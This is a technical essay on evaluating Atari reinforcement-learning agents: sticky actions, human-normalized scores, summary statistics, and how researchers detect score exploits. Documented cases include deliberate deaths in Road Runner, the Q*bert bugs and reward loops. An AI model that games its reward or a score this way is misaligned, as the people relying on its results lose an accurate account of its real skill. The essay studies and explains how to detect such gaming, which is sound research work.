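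Older results are harder to interpret because a reader can't tell from "v4" alone whether the agent faced a deterministic game. Under the Farama Foundation's earlier naming scheme, Breakout-v0 combined random frame skips with sticky actions, Breakout-v4 had only the random frame skips, and BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 had neither. A paper needs to report the repeat probability, the frame skip and the number of no-ops for both training and testing.

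### How much the setting matters, and what it leaves out

Castro and colleagues found in 2018 that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and Rainbow, although Rainbow improved in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without sticky actions. This suggests they affect scores more than rankings, at least for agents that learn in similar ways, but the Brute shows that the ranking can change completely.

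Recent evidence is limited. In 2025, Clark and colleagues compared BTR with and without sticky actions on five games, but they trained the deterministic version only once and advised caution. Castro wrote that same year that sticky actions can affect a game's difficulty and help rule out trivial open-loop policies, especially when combined with no-op starts.

A broader criticism comes from Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*. They call sticky actions, no-op starts, human starts and random frame skips "narrow in scope," because an agent that copes with one kind of uncertainty may fail with another. Their benchmark distinguishes five kinds:

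- The console may not carry out the agent's action.
- Random events may occur regardless of what the agent does.
- The rules may change during play.
- The agent may have to work out the state of the game from the picture.
- Important information may be missing from the picture.

The fourth kind is simply the normal Atari screen. Barsainyan and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and STORM, another agent that learns a model of the game, for 100,000 steps on different versions of four games. These are some of the average scores in Breakout, over three runs:

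| Version of Breakout | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal game | 60.7 | 24.2 |
| 30% of actions replaced by random ones | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 25% of hits on a block do not count | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Ball mostly invisible after 300 steps | 14.9 | 20.5 |
| Ball mostly invisible throughout | 10.7 | 12.1 |

DreamerV3's normal score varied widely between runs, so the size of its drop is uncertain. STORM's scores were steadier, and they also fell. Boxing scores suffered less, probably because a player can retreat and recover from a wrong move, while one wrong move in Breakout can lose the ball.

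These results are not evidence against sticky actions. Barsainyan and colleagues mention sticky actions as an example of their first kind of uncertainty, but their experiment used random actions, which Hausknecht and Stone had found more harmful than repeated ones.

They also tested whether the agents' learned models captured randomness. In Bank Heist, where the player drives from city to city robbing banks, they gave each step a 0.1% chance of moving the player to a different city. The measured variance of the game rose by about 300, but the variance the models predicted hardly changed. The test lasted only 1,000 steps, which would include about one such jump on average, so it is weak evidence that the models cannot represent randomness in general.

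The criticism is correct as a warning against reading too much into a test with sticky actions. But Machado and colleagues wanted only to make memorized sequences fail without making the games much harder for other agents. Their experiment with the Brute shows that sticky actions do this well.

Even with more randomness, a high score may not reflect the skill a researcher has in mind. In another version of Bank Heist, Barsainyan and colleagues hid the city blocks in 75% of frames. STORM explored the cities and scored 43. DreamerV3 scored 850 by staying near the city gates, robbing the closest banks and driving on to the next city, which let it avoid most of the added difficulty.

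## Reporting the score and comparing it with human players

A score of 418 is excellent in Breakout and dismal in Asterix, where random play already earns 210. To compare results across games, researchers convert each score to a common scale. The usual one is the human-normalized score, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, write as

(agent − random) / (human − random)

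where the three terms are the average scores of the agent, of random play and of a human reference. Random play comes out at 0% and the human at 100%. An agent can fall below the first or go far beyond the second.

Double DQN's result in Breakout is a good example. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists 418.5 points for the agent, 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human:

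(418.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 416.8 / 28.8 ≈ 14.47

This is 1,447%. Toromanoff and colleagues list a world record of 864 and a random score of 1.5. With those numbers, the calculation becomes

(418.5 − 1.5) / (864 − 1.5) = 417 / 862.5 ≈ 0.48

or 48%. The same agent is either fourteen times as good as a human or about half as good, depending on the human.

### Three human references

For ALE's first benchmark, Bellemare and colleagues asked someone who had never played Atari games to play five episodes of a few of them. They said they weren't trying to provide an accurate human benchmark. The 2015 DQN paper used a professional games tester, whose scores became the standard reference. Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using world records instead.

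The choice matters even more in Seaquest than in Breakout. *Dueling Network Architectures* lists 5,861 points for DQN, which the three references turn into very different percentages:

| Human reference | Random play | Human | DQN's normalized score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beginner | 108 | 156 | 11,985% |
| Professional tester | 68 | 42,055 | 14% |
| World record | 88 | 999,999 | 0.6% |

Papers report different scores for "the professional tester". The Double DQN paper lists 15,693 points in Ms. Pac-Man and 4.3 in Boxing, while *Dueling Network Architectures* lists 6,952 and 12.1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* still used the second set of scores in July 2026. It and the Double DQN paper both credit their figures to the 2015 DQN paper, so at least one attribution must be wrong.

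Double DQN's 3,210 points in Ms. Pac-Man give a human-normalized score of 19% with the first set of reference scores and 44% with the second. Its 81.7 points in Boxing give 1,943% with the first set and 680% with the second. A paper therefore needs to print its reference scores, not just name the tester.

### The world-record study

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the tester is too weak a reference for claims of superhuman play. In July 2019 they found records for 58 of their 61 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that registers video-game scores. They had to estimate a few of the scores. The record for Enduro, for example, was a distance.

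On a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%, the human records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. The original Rainbow agent had a median of roughly 200% and a mean of roughly 800%. Most of the records' mean comes from Video Pinball, where the tester scored only about 1,900 points more than random play, so the record of 89 million points counts as about 4.6 million percent.

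The researchers then set each record to 100% and compared Rainbow's published scores with those of a Rainbow agent they had trained themselves:

| Rainbow | Median | Mean | Records beaten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As originally reported | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
| Retrained under stricter settings | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |

Both rows use 200 million training frames and games of up to 30 minutes. The stricter settings, which Machado and colleagues recommend, are sticky actions, no life signal, and all 18 joystick actions. Under these settings, Rainbow covered less than 3% of the distance from random play to the record in half of the games.

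Training on all the games took about a year of computing on one graphics processor, so Toromanoff and colleagues ran most games only once. They repeated 14 games five times and found that the median over those games varied by about 0.2 percentage points. The drop from 4.20% to 2.61% is much larger, so it is unlikely to be luck.

World records are a demanding reference, but they are not directly comparable with agents' scores, because a record is the best game anyone has registered and an agent's score is an average over many games. An agent that beats the record in one game out of ten may still average far below it.

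In some games an agent cannot beat the record. The Bowling record is a perfect 300 and the Pong record is 21, the most the rules allow. The study counts an agent as superhuman only if it scores above 100%, which is impossible in either game. In seven others, including Seaquest and Asterix, the record is 999,999 or exactly one million, probably because the score counter reached its limit.

Other records look weak, perhaps because few people tried to set them. The record in Star Gunner is 77,400 points, while the agent in *Dueling Network Architectures* averaged 89,238 in 2015. Neither the tester's score nor the record represents human ability well in every game, though the records are much better evidence of what people can achieve.

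### Later agents against the records

*Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang et al., 2023) reports that its agent, LBC, beat 24 human world records across 57 games. LBC trains several policies and learns how to blend them. It trained on a billion frames per game, or about 193 days of play. On the same measure, Agent57 beat 18 records and its faster successor, MEME, beat 16.

This is a big improvement on Rainbow's one or two. But LBC still failed to beat the record in more than half of the games, which would be hard to guess from its mean of 10,078% on the tester's scale.

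Most researchers still use the tester as their reference. Clark and colleagues report that BTR, their 2025 agent, equals or exceeds the human score in 52 of 60 games. In Asteroids it scored 153,589 points, which is 328% on the tester's scale and 1.5% on the record scale. But it beat some of the 2019 records, scoring 19,064 in Assault against a record of 8,647, and 44 in Ice Hockey against 36.

### The best policy or the latest one

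An agent rarely improves steadily during training, so researchers also have to decide which stage of training to report. The Double DQN paper follows the 2015 DQN paper's procedure, testing the agent after every million steps, 50 times in all, and keeping the best policy.

If researchers publish the winning test result itself, it will be too high on average, because the best of 50 tests probably benefited from luck. The Double DQN paper happens to contain a formula for this effect. Van Hasselt and colleagues derived it to explain why Q-learning, which takes the highest of several uncertain estimates, tends to overestimate its actions. If m options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the truth on average by

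(m − 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose an agent's true average stays at 1,000 points throughout training, and each of the 50 tests misses it by up to 100 points in either direction. The best test will then show, on average,

1,000 + 100 × 49/51 ≈ 1,096

although the agent never got any better.

Machado and colleagues point out that testing the chosen policy again, independently, removes this bias, and they note that *Dueling Network Architectures* did this. Double DQN uses a second network to correct Q-learning in much the same way.

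A second test still doesn't show what happened during the rest of training. In Centipede, Machado and colleagues found that Sarsa, a simpler learner than DQN, reached a high score early on and then lost the ability to repeat it. DQN's best score was much lower, but its play was more stable. A table of best policies would show Sarsa's higher score but not this difference in stability.

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes, ideally after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. An agent whose performance collapses late in training then gets a low final score. Readers can also compare agents at an early stage, which helps researchers who can't run the full 200 million frames.

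Agents often take random actions to explore while they train, which lowers their training average in games that need precise control, such as Phoenix. A separate test without exploration is therefore a better measure of how well the finished agent plays, but the training average is a better measure of whether the algorithm learns reliably.

Many researchers still report the score of the best policy found during training. Clark and colleagues tested BTR every million frames and used the best single evaluation for each game, "as is standard." Each evaluation covered 100 episodes, so luck probably added little to the scores, but picking the best evaluation still favors agents whose performance fluctuates during training.

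The same difference complicates the re-evaluation of Rainbow. Toromanoff and colleagues report averages over training episodes for their own agent, while the original Rainbow scores came from the best policy. Some of the drop from 4.20% to 2.61% may therefore come from this difference in reporting rather than from sticky actions, lives or the joystick.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Few readers want to compare 57 pairs of scores, so papers summarize them. The mean is easy to understand, but a few games can dominate it. In the Double DQN paper, random play earns 16,257 points in Video Pinball and the human tester earns 17,298. Because this gap is so small, Double DQN's 70,009 points give a normalized score of 5,165%. This one game contributed about 105 percentage points to the agent's mean of 330% over 49 games.

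The median is the score in the middle game when the games are ordered by score, and for Double DQN it was 115%. The mean and median can rank agents differently. Gorila, a version of DQN that trained on many machines at once, had a mean of 495%, well above Double DQN's, but its median of 96% was lower.

The median barely changes with a single extreme result, but it also barely reflects most real progress. An agent could improve from very poor to expert play in the ten hardest games without changing the median.

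The interquartile mean is a compromise that has become common in recent papers. It leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Suppose an agent's scores in eight games are 0%, 10%, 50%, 80%, 120%, 200%, 600% and 5,000%. The mean is 758% and the median is 100%. The interquartile mean is

(50 + 80 + 120 + 200) / 4 = 112.5%

With several training runs per game, researchers usually pool all the runs before removing the two quarters.

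BTR has an interquartile mean of 7.4, or 740%, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow and 9.6 for both MEME and DreamerV3. It scores below the human tester in eight of its 60 games, but the interquartile mean leaves out roughly the lowest 15. If BTR scored nothing in those eight games, its interquartile mean would hardly change. The statistic is therefore a poor guide to progress on the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where Clark and colleagues say BTR struggles.

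For comparing two agents in one game, *Dueling Network Architectures* uses another formula:

(new − old) / (max(human, old) − random)

In Breakout, its new agent scored 345.3 and Double DQN 418.5. The loss is 254 percentage points on the human scale but only 18% by this formula, because the formula divides by the older agent's lead over random play when that agent outscores the human. The 18% figure seems fairer. The formula also prevents a rise from 1% to 2% of human performance from looking like a doubling of skill.

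### Which games go into the average

Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the Atari games, using five runs per game and the interquartile mean. The ranking of the two agents could change with the subset.

The scores in *Dueling Network Architectures* show how easily this can happen. Its strongest agent adds prioritized replay, which trains more often on surprising experiences. Over 57 games, that agent had a median of 172%, compared with 118% for Double DQN. But a researcher who had tested only these five games would have reached the opposite conclusion:

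| Game | Double DQN | Strongest agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kangaroo | 12,992 | 1,792 |
| Robotank | 65.1 | 27.5 |
| Seaquest | 16,453 | 932 |
| Skiing | −9,022 | −19,950 |
| Solaris | 3,068 | 133 |

A subset of games can be misleading even if nobody cheats. Researchers often use fewer games to save computing time, and different groups choose different ones. One proposed remedy is Atari-5, a set of five games selected because results on them tend to predict the median over 57 games. When Clark and colleagues tried this with BTR, however, the prediction did not match the true median. A formula that worked for older agents may not work for a new one with different strengths.

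Castro recommends tuning an algorithm on one set of games and testing it on another, as Bellemare and colleagues did in the first benchmark. He also wants researchers to focus less on averages and more on individual games. This is good advice, though it makes papers harder to summarize, because it is more useful to know which games Rainbow improves on and what they have in common than to know that it beats DQN.

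### What "superhuman on Atari" means

The phrase usually means that an agent's average score is higher than the professional tester's, either in most games or in a summary over all of them. This is an achievement for a program that learns from the screen, but the comparison is narrow. The standard 200 million training frames are about 38 days of continuous play on each game. "Superhuman" also suggests better than any human, and beating the tester doesn't show that, because in the median game the world record is 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score.

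Using world records would correct the second problem, but no human reference can show how an agent made its points. Tennis is the clearest case. Random play scores −23.8 and the tester −8.3, so an agent that refuses to serve and finishes with zero gets

(0 + 23.8) / (−8.3 + 23.8) = 23.8 / 15.5 ≈ 1.54

or 154% of human performance. *Dueling Network Architectures* lists a score of exactly 0.0 in Tennis for two of its agents, which had probably stopped serving. They count as superhuman tennis players, although an agent that never serves never hits the ball.

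The same applies to agents that score too many points. An agent that dies on purpose in Road Runner gets full credit for any points it gains that way. "Superhuman score" would be more accurate, provided the paper also specifies the human player used for comparison.

### What a paper needs to report

Machado and colleagues, Toromanoff and colleagues, and Castro all recommend settings that papers should state. The following list is based on their advice and the problems above. If a setting differs between training and testing, a paper should give both values.

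- **Software:** the versions of ALE and of the library around it, and any corrections, such as one for scores that roll over.
- **Games:** which games the researchers tested, and which of them they also used for tuning.
- **Actions:** all 18, or the smaller set for each game.
- **Frames:** how long each action lasts and how many frames the agent sees at once. Bellemare and colleagues repeated actions for five frames and later researchers mostly for four. Castro found that changing either number can have a large effect on DQN's scores.
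- **Randomness:** the probability of repeating the previous action, and the maximum number of no-ops at the start.
- **Episodes:** what happens when the agent loses a life, and any limit on playing time or on time without a reward.
- **Rewards:** how the algorithm rescales them, and the discount factor.
- **Amount of training:** the number of frames, including skipped ones. The popular "100k" benchmark counts 100,000 choices by the agent, which makes 400,000 frames.
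- **Choice of score:** the best policy, the final policy or an average over training episodes. For a separate test, the paper should also give the number of episodes and the share of random actions.
- **Runs:** how many times the researchers trained the agent on each game, and how much the results varied.
- **Normalization:** the random and human scores for every game, along with the agent's raw scores, so that readers can redo the calculation with a different human.

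## Watching what high-scoring agents do: documented score exploits

Readers of a paper that reports everything on this list still wouldn't know how the agent made its points. Researchers who watch recordings of high-scoring agents sometimes find a score exploit, a way of gaining points that departs from what the game's designers and players think the game is about. Most of these discoveries are accidental, and many are never published. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collected 26 stories of surprising behavior from across machine learning, 16 of them new to the literature. The published Atari cases are therefore probably a fraction of what researchers have seen, and they can't show how common exploits are.

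### Road Runner: dying to repeat the easy level

In Road Runner, the player flees from the Coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that get themselves killed on purpose on the first level, even though they could easily survive it by running away. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

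Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose an agent with three lives can collect 5,000 points on the first level but only 500 per life on the second. If it goes straight on, it finishes with

5,000 + 3 × 500 = 6,500

If it gives up two lives near the end of the first level, and each death lets it replay a stretch worth 3,000 points, it finishes with

5,000 + 2 × 3,000 + 500 = 11,500

Dying stops being the better strategy once the agent can score more than 3,000 points per life on the second level. But an agent that keeps returning to the first level gets little practice on the second, so it may never learn to score that much there.

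Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agent's behavior lower its score, although a very different way of playing would score far more. They add that a human gamer would never get stuck in it. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 2,038,100 points, which suggests how many points the agent misses by not learning the later levels.

The exploit was already well known in 2017. Saunders and colleagues credit the 2016 exploration paper by Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues for it. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues remark that agents in Road Runner typically learn a score exploit that differs greatly from human play. Their own agent began by imitating a person whose best game reached 20,200 points, and it kept recordings of that person's play in its memory throughout training. It later beat that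 score, and after 36 million steps it did about as well as a similar agent trained without human examples. The human examples probably didn't stop it from learning the exploit, though similar scores are weak evidence that two agents play the same way.

Reward clipping did not cause this exploit, because neither team clipped rewards. Saunders and colleagues divided them by 100, and Hester and colleagues scaled them logarithmically. Life-loss termination should remove the incentive to die, as in the earlier example of dying as a shortcut, but neither team tested this. Sticky actions would probably disrupt only some of the deaths.

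### Q\*bert: a fatal leap and a blinking pyramid

In Q\*bert, the player has to change the color of a pyramid's platforms while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found two exploits in the game using an evolution strategy, a type of algorithm from the 1970s. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of the current network, changed the 1.7 million weights of each copy slightly at random, and let each copy play one game. A weighted average of the 50 best copies became the network for the next round.

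This algorithm used only the final score, not the individual rewards, so it didn't clip or discount rewards. The researchers let every game continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. Games began with up to 30 no-ops and stopped after 25,000 choices, or about 28 minutes of play.

In one solution, the agent collects some points and then stops working on the level. It waits until a purple, spring-shaped enemy is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy jumps after it and dies. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one, and it keeps repeating this cycle.

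*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives a different account, although Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among its contributors. It says a known bug keeps the game from counting the leap as a lost life. The agent therefore found either a worthwhile trade within the rules, as in the first account, or a fault in the program. Logging the number of lives during one such game would show which account is right.

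The other solution was new even to experts. The agent completes the first level and then hops between platforms, seemingly at random. For reasons nobody has explained, the game doesn't advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blink and the agent keeps gaining points until the time limit, finishing with close to a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best score at around 24,000. They also report that the original developers of Q\*bert, who had made a different version of the game, didn't know about the bug.

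Lehman and colleagues add that the game's counter only goes up to 99,999 and rolls over many times during the exploit. This is hard to reconcile with the published score, because a five-digit counter with no correction for rollovers could never give a final score above 99,999. Either ALE corrected for rollovers or the counter has six digits, as Go-Explore's scores of just under a million in the same game suggest.

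Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three agents on Q\*bert and tested each on 30 games:

| Training run | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,094 |

The same network exploited the bug in only 8 of the 30 test games and got a low score in the other 22, so the average of 263,242 doesn't describe a typical game. Eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at about 6,000 would produce almost exactly this average and deviation. The agent with the best average therefore probably scored less in most games than the agent with the second-best average.

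The training procedure helps explain why the exploit was so unreliable. Each copy of the network played only one game per round, so a copy that triggered the bug by luck ranked as high as one that could do it every time. The best copy in a round received about 8% of the total weight whether it won by ten points or a million, so a larger score from the bug brought no extra weight.

### Loops on small rewards

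An agent can also get stuck on a reward so small that it ends up with a poor score. Toromanoff and colleagues saw this in Bank Heist, where a bonus reappears whenever the player changes level. Their agent learned this and kept collecting the same bonus until the game timed out, throughout its training. They found very similar behavior in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

These agents trained with sticky actions and with episodes that ended only at game over, so neither setting prevents the problem. A loop like this needs no exact timing, and an agent that misses the bonus can try again.

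Clipping does make the loop more attractive. Suppose the bonus is worth 10 points and the agent can take it every two seconds. Staying in the loop for 14 seconds would earn 70 points, while a 14-second trip to three banks worth 50 points each would earn 150. With clipped rewards, the loop is worth 7 and the trip 3. An agent trained on unclipped rewards would earn more by leaving, but it would first have to discover the banks. Toromanoff and colleagues list poor exploration as a separate weakness of these agents, and it probably contributes here.

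The loops keep agents' scores below the human records, which are 82,058 points in Bank Heist, 104,100 in Krull and 1,424,600 in Kangaroo. Some later agents have done far better in Bank Heist, but their results vary widely. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists an average of 87,793 for its agent MEME after a billion frames, with a deviation of 104,612. The average is above the human record, but with a deviation that large, some results must have been far below the average. The table can't show whether the best runs robbed more banks or found a higher-scoring loop.

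A scoring loop can trap a search algorithm even when it has no learned policy. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) explore Montezuma's Revenge with a group of simulated players called particles. When particles die, the algorithm replaces them with copies of the highest-scoring survivor, and it occasionally moves the whole group to the leader's position. A bug in one room can make a key reappear after the player has taken it, and each pickup earns more points. A particle that keeps taking the key soon leads the group, and the algorithm then moves all the others there. Always following the highest total score was enough to cause this, without clipping or discounting. Mhammedi and Cohan had to detect the loop and block it.

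### Valuable targets in Alien and Space Invaders

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also describe agents that concentrate on the most valuable targets, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, their best agent hit the mothership, which occasionally crosses the top of the screen, with 100% accuracy. In Alien, where the player is supposed to clear a maze, the agent took an item that makes the player invincible, then waited where new enemies appear and killed them for points. It couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out, so it must often have been killed while waiting there.

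The researchers attribute both habits to training on unclipped points. This is plausible, and agents trained on unclipped points in Ms. Pac-Man similarly hunted ghosts. But the researchers didn't train a clipped version for comparison, and their algorithm differs from DQN in many other ways.

Probably neither habit is an exploit, because people who play for points also shoot the mothership. The agents' scores were also ordinary. The three Space Invaders agents averaged between 1,648 and 2,186 points, compared with 1,669 for the professional tester, and the three Alien agents all scored below the tester's 7,128.

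### Sorting the cases by cause

Lehman and colleagues distinguish between measures that fail to capture what the researcher wants and bugs that an algorithm discovers in the software. They place both Q\*bert stories among the bugs. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use six categories for a collection of environments that includes Atari games, among them "specification gaming," "proxy optimization" and "objective misalignment." Those three are hard to tell apart in an Atari game, where the score is at once the specification, the proxy and the objective. For someone who has to decide what to repair, it is more useful to sort the cases by cause:

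| Behavior | Main cause | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking platforms in Q\*bert | Bug | Repair the game |
| Returning key in Montezuma's Revenge | Bug | Repair the game or block the repeated reward |
| Fatal leap in Q\*bert | Bug or scoring rule, depending on whether it costs a life | Check the lives, then repair the game or change the reward |
| Hunting valuable targets in Alien | Scoring rule | Change the reward |
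| Dying in Road Runner | Scoring rule and weak exploration | Give the agent practice on the second level |
| Refusing to serve in Tennis | Scoring rule and weak exploration | Give the agent practice at returning the ball |
| Bonus loop in Bank Heist | Weak exploration and clipping | Explore more and train on the real points |
| Knocking down single pins in Bowling | Clipping | Train on the real points |

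The causes overlap, but asking whether a perfect player who cared only about the final score would do the same thing separates most of the cases. Such a player would certainly use the blinking platforms, so the fault lies in the game, and a better learning algorithm will only make the problem worse. The same player would leave the loop in Bank Heist, serve in Tennis and bowl strikes, because good play in those games scores higher than what the agent does. The fault in those cases lies in the learning algorithm or in the rewards used to train it.

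Road Runner probably belongs with Bank Heist on this test. Dying helps only a player who is bad at the second level, so a perfect player would have no reason to do it. Go-Explore's sacrifice of lives in Montezuma's Revenge is a different case, because a skilled player could sensibly trade a spare life for time.

Better exploration and longer training should get rid of the Bank Heist loop, but they make an agent more likely to find a bug by chance. The Q\*bert results fit this pattern. After a fifth of the training time, the best of the three agents averaged 8,000 points, and the very high score appeared only in the longer runs.

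### Where an exploit ends and good play begins

The usual example of clever play by an Atari agent comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The agent digs a tunnel through one side of the wall and sends the ball up it. The ball then bounces around above the wall and destroys many bricks without the agent having to act. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw this in their best Breakout agent and note that reinforcement-learning agents had found a similar strategy.

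Tunneling through the wall in Breakout is much like an exploit. The agent looks for a way to score quickly with little effort, and it abandons the ordinary back-and-forth of the game. Still, human players use the same trick, and few people would object to it, because the aim of the game is to destroy the wall and the tunnel does that faster.

Surprise is therefore a poor criterion for discarding an agent's behavior. Dharna and colleagues describe a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped to win the game. Researchers who discarded every behavior that no human would have chosen would have discarded that move too.

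A bug doesn't settle the question either, because people use bugs too. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, spend years looking for them. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024) describes a run in which the player completes the game without finishing any levels, by making it load its closing credits. Speedrunners see such a run as a sign of deep knowledge of the game. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) reports that some developers fix the bugs speedrunners find, while others deliberately leave them in.

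Speedrunners agree on the rules beforehand, which Atari researchers usually don't do. Speedrunners keep separate records for "glitchless" runs, in which the player has to complete the game largely as its developers intended, and "Any%" runs, in which anything that reaches the ending is allowed. ALE has only one category, in which every point counts however the agent got it, but readers tend to interpret the results as if they came from glitchless play.

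A workable criterion is whether the behavior also advances what players would call the aim of the game. The tunnel in Breakout does, because it clears the wall, but the blinking platforms in Q\*bert don't, because the game never gets past the first level. Waiting for enemies in Alien is a borderline case, because killing them is part of the game but doesn't clear the maze. The criterion depends on human judgement, and people will disagree about some games. That seems unavoidable, since the score is the only statement of purpose in a game's code.

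### Did the agents do what the researchers asked?

One response is that the agents did nothing wrong, since the researchers defined the task as getting points and the agent in Q\*bert got nearly a million. On this view, if the researchers wanted something else, they should have asked for it. Lehman and colleagues compare such results to stories in which a genie grants a wish literally, and Dharna and colleagues write that machine-learning methods "often give you what you asked for but not what you wanted."

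This defense works for the blinking platforms, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. If the researchers asked for a high score, the agent in Bank Heist did not do what they asked. It did well on the clipped and discounted reward the algorithm used for training, but badly on the points in the results table. The agent in Road Runner also left most of the available points uncollected. It is therefore wrong to describe these agents as too good at maximizing the score.

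Even for Q\*bert, the defense only shows that the agent isn't at fault. It doesn't make the score good evidence of skill at the game. The average over the three training runs is 95,017 points. With the reference scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list, 189 for random play and 13,455 for the professional tester, this becomes

(95,017 − 189) / (13,455 − 189) ≈ 7.15

or 715% of human performance. Without the run that found the bug, the average is 10,905 points, or 81%. A reader who sees only the first percentage will conclude that the method produces superhuman Q\*bert players, although the other two agents average less than the tester.

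Whether the score is misleading depends on the claim it supports. Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the bug as a sign that evolution strategies can find solutions that other algorithms miss, and it is legitimate evidence for that. An algorithm that finds an unknown bug in a decades-old game has explored it unusually well at least once. But one successful run out of three is weak evidence of a general advantage. The researchers also ran a rival evolution strategy, developed at OpenAI, whose best Q\*bert agent scored 12,775, close to their own algorithm's second-best score.

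### How to check for exploits

The simplest check is to watch the agent play, since the loop in Bank Heist and the deaths in Road Runner are obvious to anyone who sees them. Training on 57 games with five runs each produces 285 agents. Watching one half-hour game from each would take about 143 hours, or 18 hours at eight times normal speed. That is tedious, but training a single agent took Toromanoff and colleagues almost a week on one graphics processor.

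The best Q\*bert agent exploits the bug in its highest-scoring game but plays a typical game poorly, so someone who watched only one of the two would misjudge it. A sensible minimum is to watch an agent's best game, its worst and one near the median.

Logs can point to the recordings that deserve attention. ALE already reports the number of lives, and recording it at every step costs almost nothing. Reading the current level usually takes some extra code for each game. A tally of reward sizes is easy to produce for any game, as long as the program records the rewards before clipping them. Each log catches different exploits:

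| What to log | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | The agent keeps dying at the same place while its score rises | Road Runner |
| Level | The score keeps rising but the level doesn't change | Blinking platforms in Q\*bert |
| Reward sizes | One small reward supplies nearly all the points | Bonus loop in Bank Heist |

No single log is enough to show what an agent is doing. In Bank Heist, the bonus reappears when the player changes level, so someone who counted only level changes could mistake the looping agent for one that explores quickly. Checking the tally of rewards as well would prevent that mistake.

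Researchers should also check how much an agent's score varies between different starts. A standard deviation larger than the average, as in Q\*bert, means a few games supply most of the points. This isn't always due to an exploit. The best Breakout agent of Chrabaszcz and colleagues averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, because it dug its tunnel from some starts and quickly lost the game from others. For both games, a list of all 30 scores would be more informative than the average.

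Too little variation in scores is also a warning sign. After the shorter training period, all three Q\*bert agents had a deviation of zero, meaning each got the same score in all 30 of its games, even though the games started with a random number of no-ops. The no-ops evidently didn't change how the games went, so each agent in effect played one game 30 times. Testing the agents with sticky actions would show whether they had only memorized a sequence of actions.

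Shihab and colleagues automated part of this work by building detectors for their six categories and running them on 15,247 training episodes. They also cut the frequency of the unwanted behavior by up to 54.6% in controlled experiments. They say false alarms and agents that adapt to the countermeasures make this harder in practice. A detector is therefore more useful for choosing which recordings to watch than for deciding what counts as an exploit.

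Researchers who find an exploit can report two results, as speedrunners do. For the best Q\*bert agent, these would be the number of games in which it triggered the bug and its average score in the other games.

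## Testing agents on altered versions of the games

Watching recordings can expose a score exploit, but it won't reveal an agent that makes the right moves for the wrong reason. Such an agent follows a rule that works only because two things on the screen always go together in the training game. The rule fails when someone changes a detail that a person would ignore. The best-documented case is Pong, which had seemed one of the easiest games for agents to master.

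### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions a person can read. Their software lists the objects on the screen, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and feeds these into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In Pong, the tree made little use of the ball and mostly compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's.

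The agent could win this way because the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, Delfosse and colleagues measured a 99.6% correlation between the two heights. They add that the ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

To find out whether ordinary neural-network agents did the same, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play. PPO and DQN agents with normal training fell to roughly the level of random play. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choice, had not revealed this weakness because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would hope for a good player. Such a map shows that the opponent's paddle matters to the agent, but not that the agent uses it to locate the ball.

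Making the opponent invisible leaves some doubt, because a screen with one paddle might confuse an agent that saw two in every training frame. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner change, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent.

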